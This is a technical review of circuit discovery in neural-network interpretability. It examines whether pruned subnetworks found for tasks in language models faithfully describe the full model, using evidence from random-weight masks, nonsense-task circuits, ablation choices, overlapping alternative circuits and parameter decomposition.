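### Masks on random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, gave image classifiers random weights and, instead of training them, applied a mask that set some of them to zero. Without a mask, such a network recognises about 10% of MNIST's handwritten digits, the same as guessing. To make one kind of mask, they trained a copy of the network and identified the weights that ended up large and with their original sign. They kept only those weights in the untrained network, at their random starting values. They also learned masks directly, using gradient descent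 to adjust each weight's probability of staying active. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (six convolutional layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask taken from a trained copy | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Random weights, learned mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Random weights, learned mask, rescaled | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained weights | 97.7% | 78.3% |

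The rescaling makes up for the missing weights, so a layer that keeps half of its weights doubles the ones that remain. With rescaling, a mask on random weights did as well on MNIST as ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this works because good masks tend to zero the weights that training would have moved towards zero. They therefore describe masking as a form of training.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every random weight a score and kept the top 30% in each layer. Gradient descent changed only the scores, and a weight could return to the subnetwork if its contribution would have lowered the loss. In Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights that classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as a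 trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%, so selecting random weights didn't completely replace training.

The number of available masks seems to affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible subnetworks is largest at 50%. Subnetworks of a fixed size were also more accurate when they came from a wider network, which contains more of them.

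Similar results exist for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied several masks to one layer of random weights, and each mask produced a different layer. With a trained embedding, the resulting model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on a standard translation benchmark. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves more generally that a random transformer with enough width and four times as many layers as a given transformer very probably contains a subnetwork that imitates the given one.

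None of these networks had learned its task before the search, so claim (b), that the original model uses the subnetwork, is false for all of them. But their masks usually kept more than a tenth of the weights, while an interpretability circuit often keeps less than 1% of the nodes, which leaves fewer masks to choose from.

### Counting the masks

There are still a great many. Suppose a model has 10,000 nodes and a circuit keeps 30 of them. The number of bits needed to say which 30 is

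$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{30} \approx 291$$

Suppose the task is to read one of ten names and output one of two words. Each name has two possible answers, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, such tasks, and ten bits are enough to specify one. Picking the two words from a vocabulary of 4,000 would add only about 24 bits. The mask can therefore hold far more information than the task requires, and all of it comes from a search that used the right answers. *Slot Machines* (2021) reached 97.0% on MNIST by choosing between two fixed random values for each connection.

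The count doesn't prove that a suitable mask exists, since many masks do the same thing and most do nothing useful. But it does show how much data a convincing test needs. If the right answers were coin tosses, the probability that any of the 30-node masks matched all $n$ of them would be at most

$$2^{\,291-n}$$

With 400 independent answers, this bound is less than one in $2^{100}$, so a perfect match could hardly come from the choice of mask alone. With ten names, the bound is useless, and adding more prompts doesn't help, because a thousand sentences about the same ten people still contain only ten independent answers. A smaller circuit is somewhat better evidence, but even choosing 10 nodes out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits.

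### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori tested pruning on a task of this kind, using two-layer weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. In the real version of the task, a model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The prompts use five male and five female names. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, so the correct completion of "when rita went to the woods," became "when".

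There is no reason for a model trained on stories to contain a circuit that chooses between "is" and "when" based on whether a name is male or female, but pruning found one. It reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model already distinguishes male names from female ones, so pruning probably only had to find a route from that distinction to the scores for the two words.

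Circuits for real tasks can also misdescribe the model. In one of Drori's pronoun circuits, all the attention runs through a single head. In the original model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has none of the query or key nodes needed for this pattern, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and weakly to everything else, so averaging over the whole sentence gives nearly the same information as attending to the name. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, but this head does find it in the original model.

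Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. Some of these nodes came from a simplified indirect-object task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first of the two names.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, name task | negative on female names | positive on male names |
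| Attention output, name task | its sign at the end shows the first person's gender | its value at the end doesn't depend on the first name |
| MLP output, question-mark task | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

The change in the first-layer node is the least serious, because the node distinguishes the same two groups in both models. Removing an input that had added a fixed amount for every name would shift the node's activations in this way. The other two nodes gained a new role, because pruning changed the inputs they receive from other parts of the network.

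### Two rules that agree on the pruning data

Drori's most damaging test used new prompts. In all the name sentences used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then use either of two rules:

- Output the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Output the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

The two rules give the same answers on the pruning data and opposite answers when both people have the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

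Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the target OpenAI's researchers used. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the wrong rule, while others got those prompts right. Two runs with the same settings could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how the model chooses a pronoun, and the loss on the pruning data would not show which was wrong.

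The second rule may not come entirely from the pruning. The model does slightly worse on same-gender prompts, as one would expect if the second name had a small influence on its answers. In that case, pruning could have isolated a minor part of the computation that was then mistaken for the whole.

### How layer normalisation can amplify a weak signal

Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, and again before the final logits. This step, layer normalisation, divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. In a simple version, for a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

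$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Suppose the stream has size 10 in the full model, and ten nodes each add 0.2 in the direction that raises the correct logit. Their total is 2, which becomes 0.2 after dividing by the stream's size. A circuit with only two of those nodes adds 0.4. If pruning has also shrunk the stream to size 1, the signal after dividing is still 0.4, twice that of the full model. The circuit then appears to explain the whole answer, even though it contains only a fifth of the nodes that produced it.

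Drori found that the stream before the final normalisation was smaller in pruned models, as this explanation requires. The effect might also help the head with uniform attention, which weakens the signal from the name by averaging over the whole sentence. Zhou and colleagues' rescaling has a similar purpose, although they added it deliberately.

One remedy is to freeze the normalisation by running the original model on the same prompts, recording the number each normalisation step divides by, and using those numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 0.04 instead of 0.4. Drori found that freezing made circuits much larger at a given loss.

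Freezing didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved circuits from the model with 3,072 residual channels but worsened those from a model with 1,024. Drori had no explanation for the difference. All 100 runs on a model used pruning settings from a single search, so the settings may have happened to suit one model better than the other. Drori still considers freezing the right choice because it prevents one way of cheating.

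### How far the criticism goes

The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one. Circuit size is therefore some evidence of what the model has learned, and a nonsense task can serve as a baseline for judging whether a circuit is notably small.

Drori's results also concern the pruning method and provide little evidence on whether sparse training is worthwhile. They come from two-layer models, which Drori pruned with zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation in much deeper models. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post, however, had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's circuits have the same faults, though they came from a very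 similar search.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with random weights, arguing that if you search through enough oddly shaped pieces of metal, you will eventually find one that works as a screw, but this doesn't mean you can learn nothing about a real screw's purpose from its shape. The objection is fair, since finding working subnetworks in random networks doesn't show that a circuit in a trained network is accidental. But it does show that a circuit could be accidental even if it works.

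### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter who works on splitting a model's weights into separate mechanisms pointed out that many nodes in a large network have effects that cancel. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3. The full model never outputs "is". A search can still find a circuit that does, but only by keeping the first node and ablating the second.

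The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. With $n$ nodes outside, this is one of $2^n$ possible combinations. If those nodes really don't matter for the task, the circuit should work whichever of them are on. The commenter proposed ablating random subsets, or letting an adversary pick the subset that does the most damage:

$$\min_{K}\ \max_{r}\ L(K, r)$$

Here $K$ is the size-limited set of nodes in the circuit, $r$ specifies which other nodes to ablate, and $L$ is the loss on the task. In the example, the adversary would leave the second node on, and the score for "is" would fall back to zero. This method also removes the need to freeze layer normalisation, because the adversary can leave enough nodes on to keep the stream near its usual size.

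If the adversary can choose a different subset for every prompt, it can combine small amounts of noise until even a faithful circuit fails. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this idea into a method for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces that add up to roughly the original matrix. On a given input, the model should need only a few of these pieces, and fully or partially ablating any combination of the others should barely change its output. Their previous method checked random combinations, while the new one trains against adversarial ones. This work shows that adversarial ablation is practical in a small language model, but it doesn't test any of the circuits described so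 far, because the pieces are different from neurons or heads.

### The choice of ablation changes the verdict

Even without an adversary, a circuit's score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same combination of settings. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only the positions left out of the circuit's description. Mean ablation gave higher scores when the mean was taken over more prompts.

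The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation to get their figure of 87% for this circuit, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages with the second.

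Some of this disagreement arises because the ablation partly defines the task, as it did for the compiled transformer that needed character positions. On that transformer and another compiled from a known program, three search methods appeared to miss parts of the correct circuit. They recovered it perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace each ablated component with the constant that minimizes expected loss. Their circuits are smaller and have lower loss than those from earlier kinds of ablation. But fitting the constants is another way of using data to make the circuit work, so the smaller size doesn't show that the circuits are more faithful.

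Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the usual score, KL divergence from the full model, can at least identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran four search methods, including EAP and ACDC, on four language-model tasks and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They judged the circuits on new prompts, on most tasks by whether they gave the same answers as the full model. The worse circuit had the lower KL divergence in 18% of pairs with resample ablation, 28% with mean ablation and 41% with zero ablation.

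The comparison is somewhat unfair to mean and zero ablation, because the test on new prompts always used resample ablation. With resample ablation throughout, the circuits that wrongly scored higher were only one or two percentage points worse on average, on a test of 100 prompts. Zero ablation led to much larger mistakes when Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for the later-year task by swapping some of its edges. The worse variant scored higher in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs it was about 26 points less accurate on average.

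Their explanation is that the remaining parts of the model receive unfamiliar inputs, and the score partly measures how well a circuit handles them. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals, looking for one that corrected the ranking. They found one for 96 pairs, and the corrections also held on new prompts. Because only one set had to work, 96% overstates how easily the rankings change. In 60 pairs, though, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

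### Checks for a claimed circuit

No single test establishes that a model uses a circuit, but these results suggest five checks that together make it much harder to mistake an artefact of pruning for a circuit the model uses.

1. Test the circuit on new inputs, especially ones where rival rules give different answers. Drori's same-gender prompts are a good model. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and found serious failures in the indirect-object and docstring circuits. OpenAI's bracket circuit passed a check of this kind on long nested lists.

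2. Prune the same model for a nonsense task with the same inputs. If the nonsense circuit is about as small as the real one, the real circuit's size is no evidence that training produced it.

3. Run the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Researchers more often compare a circuit with random edges from the same trained model, as *MechRL* (2026) and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) do. That is a weaker control, because it shows only that the search did better than chance. Drori's nonsense circuit would almost certainly pass it.

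4. Vary the ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several measures for each circuit because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Random and adversarial subsets belong here as well. A failure under one kind of ablation needs an explanation but doesn't always disqualify the circuit, since zero ablation may remove something that the task takes for granted. Some of Senthil Kumar's docstring circuits failed when the ablation changed.

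5. Compare activations and attention patterns with the original model's on the same prompts. The numbers needn't match exactly, because ablation changes what each node receives, but a node should respond to the same things in both models. This is the most direct check of claim (b), and the pronoun circuit with uniform attention fails it.

Comparing activations can't reveal important nodes that the circuit leaves out. Drori looked for such nodes by ablating the original model's nodes one at a time and checking how many of the 20 whose ablation did the most damage were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep the activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still describe how the model does the task.

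## Whether small circuits add up to a description of a large network

The five checks can help show that a model uses one circuit for one task. Claim (c), that the whole model is a collection of such circuits, is much broader and could be false even if every task had a circuit that passed every check. For instance, all the circuits might use the same parts of the model, or each might describe the model's behavior only on the prompts researchers used to find it.

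### Two pictures of a general model

The two pictures of generality that Michaud and colleagues describe, many task-specific circuits or a single unified algorithm, predict different results. The first row of this table comes from their discussion, and the other two follow from the same reasoning:

| Experiment | Many task-specific circuits | One unified algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prune the model for one task | A small, competent specialist remains | A strong specialist needs most of the model |
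| Remove one task's circuit | Other tasks survive | Most tasks fail together |
| Compare circuits for unrelated tasks | Little overlap | Heavy overlap |

The experiments so far don't clearly favour either picture. GPT-2's small circuits for the Mary and John sentences fit the middle column. Llama 3.2 1B fits the right-hand column better, since random pruning for Python worked about as well as pruning by score after recovery training.

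A model could also be more fragmented than either picture suggests. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one algorithm. The parts of such a model would be smaller than the tasks people have names for, so a search for "the addition circuit" would return several unrelated heuristics.

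### Several circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task with different edges. They learned a mask over the edges, as in Edge Pruning, but set the closed edges to zero, so a corrupted prompt couldn't supply any information. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on its edges:

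$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set that the earlier circuit used, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. The rest of the loss rewards a circuit that gives good answers, uses few edges, and leaves the network unable to do the task when removed.

On the Mary and John sentences, the search found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both got every answer right. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, pairs of circuits shared 5–11% of their combined edges and reached accuracies between 91% and 100%. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches for the Mary and John task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Together the 20 circuits used 7,382 edges, or about 23% of the edges in GPT-2.

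Chen and colleagues explain why one task can have several circuits with little overlap by the way the residual stream adds up contributions. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the margin between the answers "Mary" and "John", and a circuit needs a margin of 5. Any five of the ten edges then form a circuit, which gives 252 circuits, and each shares no edges with the circuit made of the other five. A real model has far more edges, and so far more combinations. Chen and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about linearity, that several circuits with little overlap must exist for the same task.

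They also claim that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their results give this less support. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, which would mean the two have a common core. Or perhaps the second circuit works only when the search has closed the edges that interfere with it, in which case it would fail the adversarial ablation test. The search also directly rewarded this drop in accuracy, so the drop is weak evidence that GPT-2 depends on either circuit.

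The overlap is small but well above chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, not 96, and 20 random sets would almost certainly have no edge in common. On their own, the 11 edges that all 20 circuits contain reach over 90% accuracy, and three of those edges reach 86.7%. Those three form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP, then to one attention head near the end of the model, and then to the logits.

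This chain probably isn't how GPT-2 finds the answer. The chain's attention head is one of Wang and colleagues' two Negative Name Movers, which normally attend to Mary and lower her score. In the three-edge circuit, the head has no input for computing its queries and keys, so it attends equally to every token. John occurs twice in the sentence and Mary once, so the head should lower John's score about twice as much, which leaves Mary ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from how often each name appears, using a head that works against that answer in the full model.

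Cutting the edges in the full model also suggests that GPT-2 doesn't rely on the chain. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher after any single cut and fell to about 31% after any two, so the edges do matter. But if they mattered simply as links in this chain, any single cut would break it and should do as much damage as cutting all three.

How many different circuits a search can find also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from several random starts. When the loss rewarded only choosing the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%, and all the circuits shared 226 edges, out of an average of about 499 per circuit. The stricter standard therefore rules out many of the alternatives, but still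 leaves more than one circuit.

### Circuits that change with the data

Searches can find different circuits for the same task even when the loss doesn't discourage overlap. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They made 100 versions of each dataset by randomly drawing prompts from it, with repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. Two circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three tasks and three models. With new datasets or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 80%.

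The search settings could matter even more. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how the search combined scores across prompts and what it substituted for closed edges. The resulting circuit overlapped with their reference circuit by only 8.6%.

Some of these circuits were poor explanations of the model. On the Mary and John sentences, the circuits in that Llama model had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. If a circuit doesn't work, its instability is better evidence about the search than about the model. Méloux and colleagues warn that instability doesn't prove that a task has several valid circuits, because small samples and rough scores could also cause it.

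One of their measurements doesn't have this problem. They computed the exact effect of cutting each edge in GPT-2 on individual prompts, rather than estimating it from gradients. Even within one narrow task, an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation that was often about half the average effect.

Better scores can still remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation, even if the activation changed unevenly along the way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each gradient by the change that happened at that step:

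$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

$M$ is the output measure, $x^k$ is the input at step $k$ between the corrupted prompt and the normal one, and $a^k$ is the activation at that step. Suppose the activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 2 during the second, while the gradient is 5 and then 1. The activation's movement changed the output by 2, and this formula gives the same number (5 × 0 + 1 × 2). EAP-IG gives 6, because it multiplies the average gradient of 3 by the total change of 2. Circuits found with the new score on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with EAP-IG.

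Two circuits with different edges may also perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found in five Pythia models with prompts of common or rare tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and the edges differed between the groups. But edges found only with one kind of token also helped on the others. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected the difference in small transformers built to use two different rules. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also reports fairly stable circuits. Repeating its search on a smaller, stricter dataset mostly kept the same edges in all four models.

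Rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit for a task more than swapping individual words within the same phrasing. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found two groups of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tried sparse training and found no strong evidence that it makes a model rely on one circuit for every phrasing.

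*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* directly measures how well a circuit found on one variant of a task works on related variants. The study used EAP-IG to find circuits for 32 variants of four tasks, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The variants differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter.

| Task | Both circuits carry over | Only one does | Neither does |
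|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but 27% on questions about the eighth object.

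Most of the failures to carry over were in one direction only, which can happen without two separate mechanisms. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers may also add two, while a circuit for adding two lacks something needed to add three. Only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of different mechanisms. The copying task is an exception, since its circuits carried over in every case.

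The study's remedy is to group prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. This separated the two variants in all seven of those pairs. On the other pairs, the circuits from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method is useful mainly where the differences are large.

### Parts that every task needs

If a model is a collection of task-specific circuits, removing one of them should damage its own task more than the others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes selected for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with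 attention heads and whole MLPs as the nodes and once with single MLP neurons.

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
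| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit, as expected if the model runs a unified algorithm. When the nodes are neurons, the same models look much more like collections of task-specific circuits. Because the result depends on node size, this test can't show which description is correct.

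Li and Subramani offer a partial explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP and still appear to share a component. However, some whole heads and MLPs are task-specific. Ablating those found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

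Li and Subramani also consider whether sharing is a fault. A model may generalise better because it reuses the same operation in many tasks, in which case the shared parts would deserve study for their own sake.

The 3.9% figure understates how well the neuron results support small circuits. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control subject–verb agreement in an unmodified model. Li and Subramani's 10% setting includes at least 22,900 neurons per prompt, and even their smallest setting, 1%, includes over 2,200. Many of those neurons may barely affect the answer, which alone could make their ranks change from prompt to prompt. They could still include a smaller set that matters on every prompt.

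Neuron circuits also leave some behavior unexplained. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged, probably because attention heads do most of the computation. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, these circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

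### Combining circuits

A collection of circuits can describe a model only if researchers can combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied this in *Circuit Compositions*, using string-editing operations. Li and Subramani report that circuits for similar operations overlapped, and that Mondorf and colleagues could combine them to represent more complex operations. The combinations use set operations, such as taking every part found in either of two circuits. Li and Subramani object that overlap doesn't show that two tasks share an algorithm, since the shared parts may be ones that every task needs.

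Mixed datasets give further evidence that circuits can combine. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition, for entity binding and for an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit has 5% of the model's edges. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer.

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
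|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 98% of the edges also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits. So one circuit can hold the parts for two tasks without them interfering with each other. This also means that you can't tell from a high score on a single task whether a circuit contains one mechanism or several.

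A circuit that can do either of two tasks doesn't explain how the model uses them together. Suppose a prompt asks which object is in the box whose number is 10 + 50. The model has to pass the sum to the part that looks up the box, and the edge that carries it may belong to neither task's circuit. For 100 tasks there are 4,950 possible pairs, before counting longer chains. Claim (c) depends on the assumption that explaining the individual tasks is enough to explain most of these combinations. Mixed datasets can't test this assumption because no prompt in them requires both tasks.

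### A short list of parts and a long account of them

A description of a network also has to be simpler than the network. Listing the 58 edges of GPT-2's condensed circuit takes about 376 bits, by the same formula as for a mask. But the circuit's 24 attention heads, each with four 768-by-64 matrices, contain about 4.7 million weights. At 16 bits each, these weights take about 75 million bits, about 200,000 times as many as the list of edges. Each MLP in the circuit adds another 4.7 million weights.

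The full length of an explanation is roughly

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{which parts}} + L_{\text{what the parts do}} + L_{\text{errors}}$$

where the last term covers the cases that the explanation gets wrong. Pruning edges shortens the list of parts, but it can leave the account of what those parts do as long as it was before.

The modular addition network, by contrast, has a short description, even though a list of its active neurons would be long. Naming the five frequencies it uses, out of 56, takes only about 22 bits, and their strengths and one line of trigonometry supply most of the rest of the description. This is much closer to what people hope for from interpretability, and it didn't require a small subnetwork.

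Sharing between tasks is also less of a problem if the goal is a short description. If 100 tasks use the same 14 MLPs, researchers have to explain those MLPs only once, and each additional task adds a list of perhaps a few hundred bits. If every task has its own circuit, each explanation may be short, but their total length grows with the number of tasks. Heavy overlap is therefore evidence against a collection of separate circuits, but not against a compact description of the whole model.

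Somebody has to describe the shared parts for every kind of input, which is difficult. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this for single weights in OpenAI's sparse model, and only 15% of their descriptions passed the strictest test. An MLP in an ordinary language model has millions of weights, and few of them are zero.

### Weaker versions of the assumption

For a narrow task with fixed wording, researchers can often find a small sufficient circuit without changing any weights. "A circuit for the task" is a more accurate name for it than "the circuit", since other searches may find different ones. The circuit can be sufficient even if the full model doesn't use it.

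An account of the model that covers one kind of prompt at a time has better support. When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using the three-edge chain, it found no good circuit for the Mary and John task as a whole, but it still found sparse, accurate circuits for each order of the names, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". Narrowing the prompts makes each circuit easier to trust, but it requires more circuits and a way to decide which one applies to a new prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* lists how to make that decision as an open question.

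Small circuits also become easier to find after suitable retraining, as in Draye and colleagues' sparse-attention models, but those circuits describe the retrained model, not the original.

### Splitting the whole network into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition starts with the whole network instead of a task. The pieces into which Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix are themselves very simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other:

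$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the one it writes. $g_c$, between 0 and 1, estimates how much the piece is needed for the current input. To test these estimates, the method multiplies each piece by $m_c$ and checks whether the network's output changes. When $g_c$ is 1, $m_c$ is 1 and the piece stays fully on. When $g_c$ is 0, $m_c$ equals $r_c$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and an adversary searches for the values of $r_c$ that change the output most.

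Training also keeps the sum of the $g_c$ on each input small. Otherwise, the method could mark every piece as necessary and pass every test.

This method avoids several problems with separate circuits. The same set of pieces has to work for all inputs, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a task. The pieces also have to account for all the weights, including those that no known task uses. And because the adversary can turn unneeded pieces back on, the method can't succeed by switching off whatever interferes, as some of Chen and colleagues' circuits may have done.

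Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition covers a language model about half the size of GPT-2 small. It tests whether a network consists of simple parts much more directly than another circuit for the Mary and John sentences would. But it covers only one small model, and a successful decomposition wouldn't by itself make the description shorter. In a 768 by 3,072 matrix, like those in GPT-2's MLPs, each piece takes 3,840 numbers, so a list of more than 614 pieces is longer than the matrix. For the description to be shorter, people must be able to describe the pieces in a few words, as they can describe the frequencies in the addition network.
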